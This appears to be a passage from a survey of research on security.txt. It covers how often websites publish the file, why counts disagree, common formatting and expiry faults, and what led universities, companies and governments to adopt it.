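A later count also found that the most popular sites were more likely to have a file. Hitch and Bell scanned the Tranco top million every day for 16 months. They found a file on about 0.5% of those sites in January 2022, but the share among the top 100 peaked above 18% during the scans.

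The researchers offer similar explanations for why popular sites publish the file more often. These sites tend to belong to large organisations, which have security staff and more to lose from a break-in, and which may attract engineers who keep up with new conventions. This is plausible, but none of the researchers tested it, and a count alone can't establish the cause.

The gradient makes a single percentage for "the web" hard to interpret. *You Get What You Sample* (2026), a paper on how researchers choose sites for security studies, distinguishes between studies of prevalence and studies of impact. Prevalence studies estimate how common something is across a large population of sites, while impact studies assess how much it matters, often by looking at a small number of prominent sites. The top 100 is a reasonable sample for studying impact because those sites have so many users, but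 a poor one for estimating how often a reporter will find a file on an arbitrary website.

Even the top million may not represent the whole web. *A Long Way to the Top* (2018) compared top-sites lists with the general population of .com, .net and .org domains. About 75% of the domains on the Alexa list supported encrypted connections, compared with 37% of the general population. Some of the newer counts described below suggest that security.txt is more common outside the top million than in it, which is the opposite of what the encryption figures would lead one to expect.

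Small, selected groups can have much higher rates. *Do (Not) Tell Me About My Insecurities* (Neef, Schlunke and Hennig, 2025) found 25 new files among Germany's 40 largest listed companies between 2023 and 2025, and Eckstein and colleagues saw the number of German universities with a file rise from 20 to 59 out of 420 within a year. Such groups probably explain why *The Coverage Gap* (2026), a study of critical infrastructure in Chile, summarizes earlier research as showing "low single-digit to low double-digit adoption" outside the technology sector. A group like the German universities can reach double digits, but the counts of a million sites or more all found rates well below 10%.

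### Following the same sites over time

The weekly percentages in Poteat and Li's study hardly moved between January 2020 and April 2021, but sites may still have been adopting the file. The researchers downloaded a new Alexa list for every crawl, and the sites on it kept changing. If a site published a file in March and fell out of the top 100,000 in April, it would disappear from the figures, and a site without a file might replace it.

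They therefore went back to the sites on their first list, from 29 January 2020, and estimated how likely these were to adopt the file over time. The crawler visited only sites on the current list, so it stopped collecting data on many of the original ones. To account for this, they used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when patients leave a trial early. The method uses each patient's data for as long as it is available. The event of interest, often death in medical studies, was here the publication of a security.txt file.

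The method Poteat and Li used, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, works through the crawls one at a time. At each crawl $i$, let $n_i$ be the number of original sites that are still under observation and have no file yet, and let $d_i$ be the number of those that turn out to have published one. The estimated share of sites still without a file is the product of the shares that held out at each crawl:

$$S = \left(1-\frac{d_1}{n_1}\right)\left(1-\frac{d_2}{n_2}\right)\left(1-\frac{d_3}{n_3}\right)\cdots$$

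The adoption rate is then $1-S$, where $S$ is the estimated share of sites still without a file. Suppose 1,000 sites start without a file and 10 of them have one at the next crawl, so 99% are still without. Then 490 sites drop off the list, and 5 of the remaining 500 publish a file by the following crawl, so 99% of those are still without. Multiplying the two percentages gives 98.01%, so the estimated adoption rate is 1.99%. Dividing the 15 known adopters by the original 1,000 would give 1.5%, which is too low because it counts the 490 missing sites as non-adopters, although nobody checked them after they dropped off the list.

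On this measure, Poteat and Li found that adoption was rising slowly, and faster among higher-ranked sites. This growth had not shown up in the weekly percentages, which were flat.

The estimate assumes that sites that dropped out of the top 100,000 were as likely to adopt the file as those that stayed. That is doubtful, because sites drop out by becoming less popular, and less popular sites adopt the file less often. The true rate for the original group was therefore probably a little lower than the estimate. This casts more doubt on how fast adoption grew than on whether it grew, since the researchers saw sites on the original list adopt the file.

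### Thousands of domains, one file

Over the 15 months, Poteat and Li found a security.txt file on 7,506 different domains. On any single date, about 1% of the top 100,000 domains had one. The total is higher because it includes every domain that had a file and was on the list at any point.

The 7,506 domains published only 2,192 distinct files. Of these files, 81% appeared on only one domain each, but one appeared on 2,025 domains. Poteat and Li traced the largest groups of identical files to the blogging service Tumblr, to Google and to Shoptet, a Czech company that hosts online shops. When a company like Shoptet adds a file to every shop it hosts, the number of domains with a file rises by hundreds, although only one organisation decided to publish one.

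This affects conclusions about the files' contents as well as their number. The results can look quite different depending on whether each domain or each distinct file counts once:

| What the file contains | Share of domains | Share of distinct files |
|---|---|---|
| An email address, among those with a Contact line | 49% | 75% |
| A web link, among those with a Contact line | 49% | 18% |
| A Hiring line | 60% | 26% |
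| Czech, among those that state preferred languages | 39% | 1% |

Nearly all the Czech entries come from Shoptet's shops, so counting by domain makes Czech look like one of the main languages of vulnerability reporting. Most organisations that wrote their own file gave an email address, although the domain count suggests that security teams are as likely to want a web link as an email.

Both ways of counting are valid. Someone who has found a flaw on a shop's website needs to know whether that domain has a file, whoever wrote it. If the flaw is in the shop software, Shoptet is the right recipient because it runs the software. If the shopkeeper has left a list of customers on a public page, Shoptet may have to pass the message on. For studying why organisations adopt the file, the 2,192 distinct files are a better guide than the 7,506 domains. They still only approximate the number of organisations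 that adopted it, because one company may use several versions, and two companies could publish identical text if both link to the same service.

Findlay and Abdou also found signs of platform defaults in their crawl. The most common contacts included addresses at Shopify and at Salla, another company that hosts online shops, and the platforms appeared to have supplied the files to their customers' sites. They counted domains without grouping identical files, so their count of 4,864 probably includes many sites whose owners have never heard of security.txt.

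A larger platform could change the figures quickly, as Cloudflare has done for Report-To, a header that tells browsers where to send error reports. Helme (2026), a security researcher who has surveyed the top million sites for about ten years, found the header on 289,021 sites in June 2026. On about 97% of them, it pointed to an address at Cloudflare, which turns the feature on by default for the sites behind its network. Cloudflare served 361,366 of the 819,002 sites that responded to Helme's crawler, or 44%. If it published a security.txt file for all of those sites, adoption would rise from about 1% to at least 44% with no action by site owners.

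Cloudflare hasn't gone that far. It added a page to its control panel where customers can create and manage a file themselves, according to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Advocates for Broader Adoption of security.txt Standard for Vulnerability Reporting* (2024). In the same year, DirectAdmin and Plesk, two widely used programs for managing web hosting, added built-in support. According to SIDN's *Registrars' Association publishes security.txt plugin for WordPress*, hosting companies can use them to switch the file on by default for all their customers, with contact details the customers have already entered. Unlike Shoptet's files, these may each contain a different address, so grouping identical files wouldn't reveal that they all came from one hosting company's decision.

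### The counts since 2024

URIports, a company that monitors websites, has twice counted how many of the top million domains publish a security.txt file. *Security.txt Adoption and Frequent Implementation Mistakes* reported files on 6,816 domains, or 0.68%. *Follow-Up on Security.txt Adoption* (2025) dates that count to April 2024 and reports a new total of 12,510, or 1.25%, an increase of 84%. Both totals include files that break the rules. URIports judged 19% of the files fully compliant in the first count and 44% in the second, so the number of compliant files rose from about 1,300 to about 5,500.

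The Web Almanac's *Security* (2025) has the broadest count. The Almanac is a yearly report that volunteers write using data from the HTTP Archive, which regularly visits millions of websites, both as a desktop computer and as a phone. *Security* reports security.txt files on 1.82% of desktop sites and 1.72% of mobile sites, up from 1% in 2024. At least a quarter of these files lacked a required field, so at most about 1.4% of desktop sites had a fully valid one.

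In the most recent large count, a crawl on 13 June 2026, Helme found 9,927 sites with a valid file at the /.well-known/ address. That is 1.21% of the sites that responded, or 0.99% of the whole Tranco list. He reports an increase of only about 10% since his previous survey in June 2022.

SIDN measured the Netherlands' entire .nl domain, not just its popular sites, and found the file on 2.5% in August 2024. For Germany, Fame Systems' *Only 1.8 Percent* (2026) attributes the figure in its title to measurements by the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) as part of the Cyberdome project.

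| Count | Date | Sites | Result | What counted as a file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poteat and Li | January 2020 to April 2021 | Alexa top 100,000 | About 1% | Text that matched the format, at either address |
| Findlay and Abdou | December 2021 | Tranco top million | 4,864 (0.49%) | Plain text, valid under any draft, at either address |
| Hitch and Bell | January 2022 | Tranco top million | About 0.5% | File at /.well-known/ |
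| URIports | April 2024 | Top million domains | 6,816 (0.68%) | Any file, compliant or not |
| SIDN | August 2024 | All .nl domains | 2.5% | Test not stated |
| Web Almanac | 2024 | HTTP Archive sites | 1% | Any file, even without required fields |
| Web Almanac | 2025 | HTTP Archive sites | 1.82% desktop, 1.72% mobile | Any file, even without required fields |
| URIports | 2025 | Top million domains | 12,510 (1.25%) | Any file, compliant or not |
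| Helme | June 2026 | 819,002 responding sites from the Tranco top million | 9,927 (1.21%) | "Valid" file at /.well-known/, test not stated |
| BSI, via Fame Systems | Reported August 2026 | German websites | 1.8% | Site provides a file |

*security.txt Revisited* (2023), by Hilbig and colleagues, analyses data from 2022. Neef and colleagues cite it and the two studies from 2021 as evidence that the file was still far from widespread.

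The broader populations in the table have higher rates than the top million sites, which is surprising because adoption otherwise falls as sites get less popular. The HTTP Archive covers many more small sites than a list of the top million, and SIDN counts every .nl domain. A likely reason is that some hosting companies and website builders add the file for all their customers, most of whom run small sites. In the Netherlands, public campaigns for the file may also have helped. Nobody has yet grouped the files in these newer counts by origin, which would show how much of the difference comes from defaults.

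### Why the growth figures disagree

URIports and the Web Almanac both show adoption rising by more than 70% in about a year, while Helme shows a rise of 10% in four years. The different periods and the lack of a Helme count between 2022 and 2026 can't fully explain this gap.

Helme doesn't give his 2022 total, but an increase of 10% to 9,927 implies it was about 9,000. Six months earlier, in December 2021, Findlay and Abdou had found only 4,864 valid files on the same list, even though they checked two addresses and accepted every draft. The IETF published RFC 9116 between the two dates, so a burst of new files is possible. But URIports found only 6,816 files in April 2024, counting files of any quality. If all three numbers are right, adoption nearly doubled in six months, fell by a quarter over the next two years and then almost doubled again. That is hard to believe, especially as Poteat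 and Li saw only about one site in twenty remove its file.

More likely, at least one of the counts is off. Helme's crawler may have accepted some false success responses in 2022, which would make the starting figure too high and hide later growth. Or URIports may have missed files in 2024, for example by timing out too soon on slow servers, and then found more with an improved crawler in 2025, which would make its growth rate too high. Both explanations are conjecture, because neither Helme nor URIports describes how they separated real files from other replies.

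Differences in what counts as "valid" don't resolve the conflict either. Helme's 9,927 falls between URIports' 12,510 files of any kind and its roughly 5,500 fully compliant ones, so his test is probably stricter than checking that a file exists but looser than requiring full compliance. That could explain why their latest totals differ, but not why Helme's implied figure for 2022 is higher than URIports' for 2024, since a count of valid files should be smaller than a count of all files.

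The Web Almanac gives the best evidence of recent growth, because its 2024 and 2025 figures come from the same project and the same kind of crawl. The 2024 figure is rounded to 1%, so by itself it is consistent with almost anything from slow growth to a tripling. But the Almanac also reports that the number of files with a Policy line rose by two thirds, while the share of files with such a line fell from 39% to 37% on desktop and 34% on mobile, so the total number of files must have risen by roughly 75 to 90%. The HTTP Archive also visited more pages in 2025, which explains some of the extra files but not the higher percentage of sites with a file.

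The cause of that growth is less clear, because none of the counts separates the possible explanations. The new tools from Cloudflare, DirectAdmin and Plesk all appeared in 2024, at about the right time to contribute. The files also changed in a way consistent with automatic generation. The share with an expiry date rose from about half to three quarters in a year, and around 70% now state preferred languages, an optional field that people often omit when writing a file by hand. But organisations that followed a good guide would produce similar files, and some may have published one because of new legal duties in Europe.

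Existing data and software could settle some of the disagreement fairly easily. Helme publishes the raw data from his crawls, so it may be possible to apply the same test to the data from 2022 and 2026. Findlay and Abdou released their crawler as free software, and running it on a current Tranco list would give a figure directly comparable with their 4,864. Grouping the results by identical text and by hosting company would then show how many of the new files came from individual organisations and how many from a platform's default.

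## Stale and malformed files, and how to prevent them

In 2025, 56% of the security.txt files that URIports found on the top million domains broke at least one rule of RFC 9116. Most of these files would probably still direct a report to the right place, because the most common fault is a missing expiry date, which doesn't affect the contact address. Fewer files leave a reporter without a usable contact, and some of those comply with the RFC.

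### Files without a usable contact

Findlay and Abdou rejected 900 files in December 2021 because they had no Contact line, and called such files unusable, which is probably too harsh. Poteat and Li found no Contact line on nearly 7% of the domains with a file, but 92% of the domains without one had an OpenBugBounty line instead. It linked to the organisation's page on Open Bug Bounty, a platform where reporters and website owners can deal with each other. The field isn't part of the format, so a strict program ignores it, but a person would follow the link. About 1% of domains had neither field. In 2025, the Web Almanac found no Contact line in 5% of files on desktop sites and 6% on mobile sites, but didn't report how many had a substitute.

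Another 56 files in Findlay and Abdou's crawl gave security@example.com, the sample address from the security.txt project's website. The domain example.com is reserved for documentation, so a report sent there reaches nobody. These files were correctly formatted and made up 1.2% of those Findlay and Abdou counted as valid.

A real address can also stop working later. Johnson mentions the usual reasons: staff leave, someone deletes the mailbox, or the bug bounty programme closes. None of the large counts involved sending messages to the collected addresses, so they give no direct figure for dead contacts. In Poteat and Li's data, about 14% of the sites with a file changed its text during the 15 months, and roughly a third of those changes affected the contact details. This suggests that about one site in twenty updated its contact details in the file, but it is unknown how many sites changed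 contacts without updating it.

### Faults that matter mainly to software

In Poteat and Li's data, more than a third of the domains with an email address left out the "mailto:" prefix. A strict program then finds no valid contact, but a more tolerant one can add the prefix, since a value with an @ sign is almost certainly an email address. Foudil and Shafranovich's *RFC 9116* recommends this kind of tolerance, quoting an old internet engineering rule about being liberal in what you accept. Such tolerance has limits. A few organisations wrote their address in the style of "security [at] example dot org", presumably to hide it from spammers' software, but this also hides it from notification software.

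The most common error in Findlay and Abdou's crawl was a line with neither a field name nor a # sign. They found it in 1,399 replies, including Amazon's file and many replies that weren't security.txt files.

Findlay and Abdou also found 1,843 fields with names outside the specification. Nearly half (857) were misspellings of Acknowledgments, often with the British extra "e". Poteat and Li made the same mistake in their description of the format, and URIports found it in Google's file. The only loss is a link to a thank-you page. The 333 misspellings of Expires, usually as "Expiration", are more serious now that the field is mandatory, because software ignores the misspelt line and treats the date as missing. Another 293 fields gave the link to the disclosure policy under the wrong name, so a program looking for the policy would miss it, although a person would still see the link.

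Some publishers probably copied a template and filled in only part of it. Among Poteat and Li's distinct files, 27% of those with a Policy line and 25% of those with an Encryption line had nothing after the colon.

### How the fault rates changed

Poteat and Li found an Expires line on only 1.7% of domains (3.9% of distinct files) and were surprised that so few organisations followed a mandatory rule, but most of the files were probably older than the rule. Their crawl began four weeks before the first draft that included the field came out, and it was almost half over when Foudil and Shafranovich (2020) made the field mandatory in draft 10.

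The field became much more common after that. At least 17% of Findlay and Abdou's valid files had a date in December 2021, since 832 of the 4,864 met a draft that required one. The Web Almanac found a date in about half of files in 2024 and in 75% in 2025. URIports also found one in about half of files in 2024, but saw hardly any change the year after:

| URIports' finding | April 2024 | 2025 | Effect on a person reading the file |
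|---|---|---|---|
| No Expires line | 46% | 45% | Can't tell how old the file is |
| Date has passed | 18% | 13% | May distrust a working contact |
| Date in an invalid format | 4% | 5% | None |
| Date too far ahead | 23% | 20% | May trust a dead contact |
| Missing or wrong line endings | 31% | Not given | None |
| "Acknowledgements" | 12% | 10% | None |
| Unknown fields | 10% | 11% | Usually none |
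| Wrong content type | 3% | 3.5% | Usually none |
| Canonical line doesn't match the file's address | 29% | 26% | Has a reason to distrust the file |
| Fully compliant | 19% | 44% | |

The two counts in 2025 probably differ because they cover different sites. In the Web Almanac's data, the number of files with a date rose by about as much as the total, as expected if hosting tools wrote nearly all the new files. In URIports' data, the total rose by about 5,700 files and the number without a date by about 2,500, perhaps because popular sites rely less on such tools.

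URIports doesn't give the denominator for some of its percentages. The 2024 Canonical figure is a share of the files that have that field, but the date figures look like shares of all files. If they are, missing, expired and badly formatted dates add up to 63% of files in 2025, because a file can't have both a missing date and an expired one. Only 56% of files were non-compliant, so some of the files with date problems must have been counted as compliant. These were most likely the files with expired dates, because their dates were present and correctly formatted.

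The 13% and 5% could instead be shares of only the files with a date, which were 55% of the total. Expired files would then be 7% of all files, and files with badly formatted dates 3%. Adding the 45% with no date gives 55%, so expired files could count as non-compliant after all. Depending on the reading, between 13% and 24% of the files with a date had expired. Either way, URIports must have passed most of the files dated too far ahead, which would be correct because the one-year limit is only a recommendation.

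Of the faults listed in 2024, only the one with line endings, found in 31% of files, was common enough to explain the rise in compliance from 19% to 44%. Date faults declined by only a few percentage points. URIports doesn't mention line endings in its 2025 results. Publishers may have fixed them, or URIports may have changed its test. Many of these files probably just lacked a line break after the last line. Ecosyste.ms, an index of software projects' issue trackers, lists an early complaint that the security.txt project's own form for generating files left out the line break after Expires. If this fault explains most of the improvement, people reporting vulnerabilities would hardly have noticed the change.

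### Signatures and keys that don't work

Few publishers sign their files. Poteat and Li found signatures on 2.5% of domains (5.6% of distinct files), and URIports found them on 10% in 2024 and 11% in 2025. The Web Almanac's 2025 figure is only 2%, which again suggests that it includes many files from hosting tools, which can easily add a date but need a private key to sign.

Poteat and Li tried to verify the signatures on all 185 domains with a signed file, using the key linked under Encryption:

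| Result | Domains |
|---|---|
| Signature verified | 125 |
| No key given under Encryption | 10 |
| No standard key file at the address given | 30 |
| Signature failed, or the key or signature was malformed | 20 |

URIports used the same method and verified 40% of signatures in 2024 and 50% in 2025. These figures probably underestimate how many signatures are correct, because an organisation that signs with a different key from the one under Encryption would fail the test even if its signature were correct. They measure how often a program can check a signature using only the file and its links.

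Findlay and Abdou found signed files on 363 domains and rejected 53 of the files as invalid. They rejected 20 of these because the Encryption field used the "openpgp4fpr:" URI scheme, which they say violates the specification. However, RFC 9116 gives an Encryption field in this form as an example. Unless the 20 files contained a shortened key ID instead of the full fingerprint, Findlay and Abdou's checker was wrong to reject them.

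A broken encryption key causes more trouble than a broken signature, because a reporter may need the key before sending anything. Poteat and Li tried to download the keys linked from 544 files. About 9% of the links returned an error, and 29% of the downloads weren't standard key files, so a program could use only about 65% of the links. Half of the unusable downloads were empty. Most of the others were web pages about the key, often with the key in the text for a person to copy.

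### The dispute over expiry dates

Foudil and Shafranovich made the Expires field mandatory because someone using an outdated contact can send the details of an unfixed flaw to the wrong person. They think having no file may be better than having a stale one. Website Spec, an online guide to good website practice, likewise calls an unmonitored contact address "worse than no file at all".

Poteat and Li doubted that the Expires field is worth maintaining. They took its low use as a sign that organisations considered updating it a greater burden than the risk of outdated details, and suggested that the format might need another way to withdraw old information. Members of the IESG had raised similar doubts in January 2021. According to the IETF log, Barry Leiba thought that contact details would usually stay correct for years. Robert Wilton preferred either to omit the date and let people judge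 the information for themselves, or to give the date of the last update.

Low use of the Expires field in 2021 was weak evidence that upkeep is a burden, because the rule requiring the field was less than a year old. The field has since become common, and the share of expired files is better evidence. Poteat and Li found only one expired file, six days out of date, but few expiry dates had been in place long enough to pass. By 2025, at least 13% of the expiry dates in URIports' data had passed.

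Suppose a company's security team reads its mailbox every morning but has let its security.txt file expire. Under RFC 9116, a reporter should no longer use the address in the file. They may guess security@ and reach the same team, since 46% of the email addresses in Poteat and Li's distinct files begin that way. But they may also give up, and a program notifying thousands of companies would probably skip this one, so the team would miss a report it would otherwise have received.

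Suppose another company set the Expires date in its file to 2099 and later stopped using the mailbox. The Expires field is meant to keep reporters from relying on outdated contacts, but this one will look current for another seven decades. If the message bounces, the reporter loses a few minutes, but if the mailbox still accepts mail that nobody reads, they may wait for weeks. If the company has also given up the domain in the email address, a stranger can register it and receive the report.

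The expiry date is misleading in both cases because somebody typed it into the file, and it doesn't show whether the mailbox works. Distant expiry dates are also common. Findlay and Abdou found some in 2099 and 2222.

The Expires field would still be useful if expired files were much more likely than current ones to have dead contacts. This is plausible, since an organisation that forgets the file may also forget the mailbox. Researchers could test it by writing to contacts from both groups and comparing the bounces and replies, but none of these counts included such a test. Without that evidence, a rule against ever using an expired contact seems too strict. If the address is on the organisation's own domain, a reporter can briefly ask who handles security reports without giving details of the flaw, which limits the harm if the wrong person reads the message.

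Wilton's date of last update would work better in both examples. It wouldn't lead anybody to discard the working address, and a file last updated in 2021 would look old to a reporter in 2026. But it would never expire, so the publisher would have no deadline for checking the details. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / securitytxt/security-txt issues and pull requests* lists a proposal for a "Last Updated" field as closed and labelled "future work", and IANA has registered no such field.

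### Keeping a file current

The best argument for Expires, which Johnson makes, is that it reminds the publisher to check the file. This holds only if a person does the checking, but several projects now have software that moves the date for them. At WordPress.org, dd32's *Changeset 13988* (2024) replaced the fixed date with one that is always 6 to 12 months away. devops-actions' *Update security.txt Expires field* (2026) describes a GitHub add-on that moves the date 180 days ahead by default.

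Automatic renewal keeps a security.txt file from expiring while its mailbox still works. It also makes a dead mailbox harder to notice, because the file always looks current. A change proposed at postmarketOS, a Linux system for phones, would partly guard against this by setting the expiry date to six months after the latest build of the website. The file would then expire if the developers abandoned the site, but not if they kept building it after losing the mailbox.

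It is safer for software to prepare the new expiry date and for a person to approve it after testing the contacts. At Fedora, Fenzi submitted the latest renewal, to 10 February 2027, for colleagues to review, which at least gives a second person the chance to notice an outdated address.

Every file needs an owner, and preferably a deputy in case the owner leaves, even if the file came with a platform or other software. Findlay and Abdou found a cluster of 34 expired or soon-to-expire files with contacts at Moodle, the maker of a learning platform, and concluded that Moodle had supplied them as a default. If a default file has a fixed expiry date, it expires on every site at once, and the people who run those sites may not know the file exists.

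The owner should set the expiry date less than a year ahead and renew the file well before then. According to one entry in Ecosyste.ms's list, a yearly reminder comes slightly too late, because a file dated less than a year ahead expires shortly before it. Setting the date 11 months ahead and the reminder at 10 months leaves a month to fix problems. Findlay and Abdou recommended six months at most, mainly because a new draft came out about that often. RFC 9116 removed that reason, but a shorter interval still reduces the time a dead contact can go unnoticed.

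Automated checks can catch formatting errors and warn publishers before the file expires. For Django sites, Johnson provides tests that confirm the content type, the expected contact and a single expiry date with a time zone. He advises against a test that fails when the date is near, because it would block unrelated work on an arbitrary day, and uses a warning instead. Website Spec suggests treating the expiry date like a website security certificate's, with a calendar reminder, an automated check or both. Publishers without their own checks depend on outsiders to report problems. In F-Droid's *"Expires" is mandatory in RFC9116 security.txt, but missing*, someone told the Android app store about the missing line and linked to the store's result on Internet.nl.

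A syntax checker can find only the first two of these faults:

| Fault | How to find it |
|---|---|
| Missing or malformed Contact or Expires | Syntax checker |
| Misspelt optional field | Syntax checker, if it warns about unknown names |
| Wrong content type or Canonical address | Test of the live site |
| Sample address such as security@example.com | Comparison with the organisation's real address |
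| Empty key file or outdated policy page | Opening every link |
| Unread mailbox or broken web form | Test message |
| Encryption key that the team can no longer use | Encrypted test message |

The owner should send a test message from an outside account to every contact in the file. The test succeeds when somebody on the security team replies and can repeat a detail from the message. An automatic acknowledgement isn't enough, since a mailbox can send one for years after people stop reading it. The test is worth repeating at each renewal and whenever the organisation changes its email provider, web form or bug bounty platform.

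## What makes organisations publish a file

Most websites have no security.txt file. Researchers have emailed site owners to ask for one, governments have recommended or required it, and hosting companies have supplied it to their customers. Researchers have tested only the emails in a randomised trial, and about one recipient in fifteen responded by publishing a file. The largest measured rise in adoption was among Germany's biggest listed companies while they were expecting new EU laws, but it's hard to say how much the laws contributed.

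### Asking by email

In March 2023, 20 of Germany's 420 universities had a security.txt file. Eckstein and colleagues wanted to find out whether an email could persuade the others to publish one, and whether the wording made a difference. They divided the remaining 400 at random into five groups of about 80, with a similar mix of regions, sizes and types of university in each. On 23 March they emailed four of the groups and kept the fifth as a control.

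All the emails shared a basic text in which the senders introduced themselves as students working on a research project, explained what the file is for, pointed out that the university didn't have one and promised that it would take only a few minutes to set up. Some emails added short instructions, because earlier studies of security notifications suggested that practical help makes people more likely to act. Others named a nearby university that already had a file and linked to it. The researchers got that idea from staff at a university computing centre, who said they mostly look at what neighbouring universities do about security.

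| Email | New files after 100 days | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Basic text | 5 | 6% |
| Basic text and instructions | 8 | 10% |
| Basic text and a neighbour's example | 4 | 5% |
| Basic text, instructions and a neighbour's example | 4 | 5% |
| No email (control group) | 0 | 0% |

Suppose the emails did nothing, and the same 21 universities would have published a file anyway. The emailed groups contained about 320 of the 400 universities, so each of the 21 had a chance of about 0.8 of being in one of them. The chance that all 21 were is roughly

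$$0.8^{21} \approx 0.009$$

or about 1 in 100. (The exact figure is slightly lower, 0.8%, because each university placed in an emailed group leaves one place fewer for the next.) Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, and the emails very probably caused at least some of the new files.

The emails may not have caused all 21 files to appear. If 2% of universities would publish a file in any 100 days without prompting, there would still be about a one in five chance that none in a control group of 80 did so. In that case, around six of the 21 files would have appeared without an email.

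The trial is much less informative about wording. If all four emails worked equally well, random assignment alone would produce a spread at least as wide as the observed eight new files against four slightly more than half the time. With so few new files, only a very large effect of wording would have stood out. In *I believe it’s incredibly difficult to fight against this flood of spam*, Hennig, Veit and colleagues write that the results of research on warning emails are also often inconsistent about who should send them and how to phrase them.

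Of the 322 emails, 279 got no reply, and none of the universities explained why it hadn't published a file. The emails went to the address in each site's Impressum, the legal notice that German websites must carry, so many probably never reached anyone who dealt with security. Another 27 universities sent an automatic acknowledgement. A person followed up at only three of these, and two of the three published a file. Three cases are far too few to calculate a rate from, but they fit the explanation that most of the emails failed because they didn't reach the right person.

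The senders were also students whom nobody at the universities knew. Eckstein and colleagues suggest repeating the trial with a familiar sender, such as the BSI or the German research network's security team. That would help show how much of the indifference was to the sender rather than to the file.

Only three more universities had published a file by 11 November 2023, when the researchers wrote to all of them, including the control group, to reveal the study. Another 16 published one within a week. The message may have served as a reminder, or some universities may have acted because they now knew that somebody was checking. It was also the first email the researchers had sent to the control group. Because every university received the message, there is no way to separate these explanations, but 16 new files in a week, compared with 21 in the first 100 days, is a good reason to write more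 than once.

The number of universities with a file had nearly tripled in a year to 59 by 30 March 2024, although two universities had removed the files they published after the first email. Publishing a file takes a few minutes, but 361 universities still had none after at least one email.

### Large companies expecting EU laws

Neef and colleagues checked in spring 2023 and again in January 2025 whether the 40 companies in the DAX, Germany's main share index, had security.txt files and disclosure programmes. A company with a disclosure programme publishes rules for testing and reporting and has a process for handling the reports it receives.

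| What the company had | Spring 2023 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| File and programme | 9 | 27 |
| File only | 1 | 8 |
| Programme only | 10 | 2 |
| Neither | 20 | 3 |

Between 2023 and 2025, the number of companies with a file rose from 10 to 35, while the number with a programme rose from 19 to 29. Eight of the 25 new files came from companies that already had a programme and only needed to point to it. The other 17 came from companies that had neither in 2023, and seven of those companies still had no programme in 2025.

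One company told the researchers that it had published security.txt as a short-term step while it was still building its disclosure process, which required coordinating departments across the whole company. Its main goal was to comply with two EU laws: NIS2, a directive on cybersecurity at organisations in important sectors, and the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), which sets security requirements for products with digital components.

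Only eight companies completed the questionnaire, which asked about disclosure programmes in general, not the file specifically. Six named better security as a benefit, three named trust or reputation, and two named legal compliance. Neef and colleagues nonetheless conclude that legal certainty appears to be the most effective motivator. Two answers out of eight are weak evidence for this, although companies may also be more willing to tell researchers about security motives than legal ones.

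The legal explanation fits the timing, but so do others. The IETF had published RFC 9116 only a year before the first check, so some companies would probably have adopted it by 2025 anyway. Large companies also watch what their peers do, and nobody checked a comparable group outside the EU. Germany hadn't yet turned NIS2 into national law in January 2025, so the companies could at most have been preparing for a future duty.

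The researchers may also have influenced the result. In 2023 they wrote to the companies up to four times with questions about disclosure programmes, and they acknowledge that this may have raised awareness. This contact probably wasn't the main cause. If the companies had responded to the letters and emails as the German universities did, about two of the 30 without a file would have published one, but 25 did.

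The same companies' data protection contacts are better evidence of the effect of a legal duty. All of the companies had published contact details for their data protection officer, as the General Data Protection Regulation requires, but in 2023 half had no visible way to report a vulnerability. A lack of resources can hardly explain the difference, because each company had the same lawyers and web team for both contacts. Neef and colleagues recommend a similar rule for security contacts.

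The CRA comes close to such a rule for manufacturers. It requires them to provide an address for vulnerability reports and to name a single point of contact that users can easily find. Manufacturers can publish that contact in a security.txt file, but they must also include it in the information supplied with the product. The duty begins on 11 December 2027. DIHK, the umbrella organisation of Germany's chambers of commerce, recommends the file to help prepare for the law. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have also had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and serious incidents to the authorities, and a public contact makes it easier for outsiders to tell them about these.

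NIS2 is less specific. It lists vulnerability handling and disclosure among the security measures organisations must take, but it doesn't explicitly require a public contact. Neef and colleagues write only that a reporting channel "may become an obligation" under it. A security.txt file would be a reasonable part of such a channel, but neither law prescribes the format.

### What governments ask of public bodies

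The Dutch government became interested in the file because its Digital Trust Center had difficulty finding the right person to warn when a company had a known vulnerability. The centre's staff handled 4,600 reports in 2021, usually starting with only an IP address. According to SIDN's *Security.txt standardised as RFC 9116*, they had to work out which domain belonged to the address, search the website for a contact and hope that the warning reached the right person. The centre waited for the IETF to publish the RFC, then started a campaign for the file in autumn 2022.

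The centre also proposed security.txt for the Dutch "use-or-explain" list, and it was added in 2023. Public bodies must use the standards on this list or explain why they don't.

SIDN found a security.txt file on 61,819 active .nl websites in 2022, or 1.3%, and on 2.5% of .nl domains by August 2024. The rule for public bodies can't account for much of that rise, because they run only a small part of the nearly five million active sites. The campaign, the test on Internet.nl and the new support in hosting software all came within the same two years, so the totals don't show how much each contributed. SIDN has used financial incentives to spread two other internet standards, DNSSEC and IPv6, but decided in 2022 that it was too early to do the same for security.txt.

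In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a draft directive in November 2019 that would have required federal agencies to use the file. The directive's lead author, Cameron, supported security.txt on the IETF's mailing list during the last call on draft 08. He explained that CISA could have invented its own convention, but he preferred to contribute to an existing one with a fair number of users.

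CISA (2020) issued the final version, Binding Operational Directive 20-01, on 2 September 2020. It requires civilian agencies to publish a disclosure policy for their internet-accessible systems. The evidence conflicts on whether CISA kept the rule about security.txt. ASIS International's *OMB Instructs U.S. Agencies To Implement VDPs* (2020), a trade association's news report from the same month, lists the file as a requirement, along with a security contact in each agency's domain registration record.

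However, CISA probably did not expect every agency to have a security.txt file. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Template*, written to help other agencies comply with the directive, never mentions security.txt. Agencies must put the policy at the path /vulnerability-disclosure-policy on their main website, and the sample text tells reporters who are unsure whether a system is covered to write to a security@ address or to the contact in the .gov WHOIS record.

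CISA most likely dropped the rule, or reduced it to advice, between the draft and the final version. The policy template isn't proof of this, since it doesn't have to list every other duty in the directive. A person who knows about the fixed path can still find an agency's policy quickly, but a program would have more difficulty because it would have to pick the contact out of a page of ordinary text.

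CISA now recommends the file to every organisation as one of its priority performance goals, for much the same reason as the Dutch. In 2023 it began warning organisations about vulnerabilities that ransomware gangs exploit, and found that missing contacts led to repeated emails and phone calls. CISA's *security.txt: A Simple File with Big Value* explains the fields to newcomers, but misspells the "Acknowledgments" field as "Acknowledgements".

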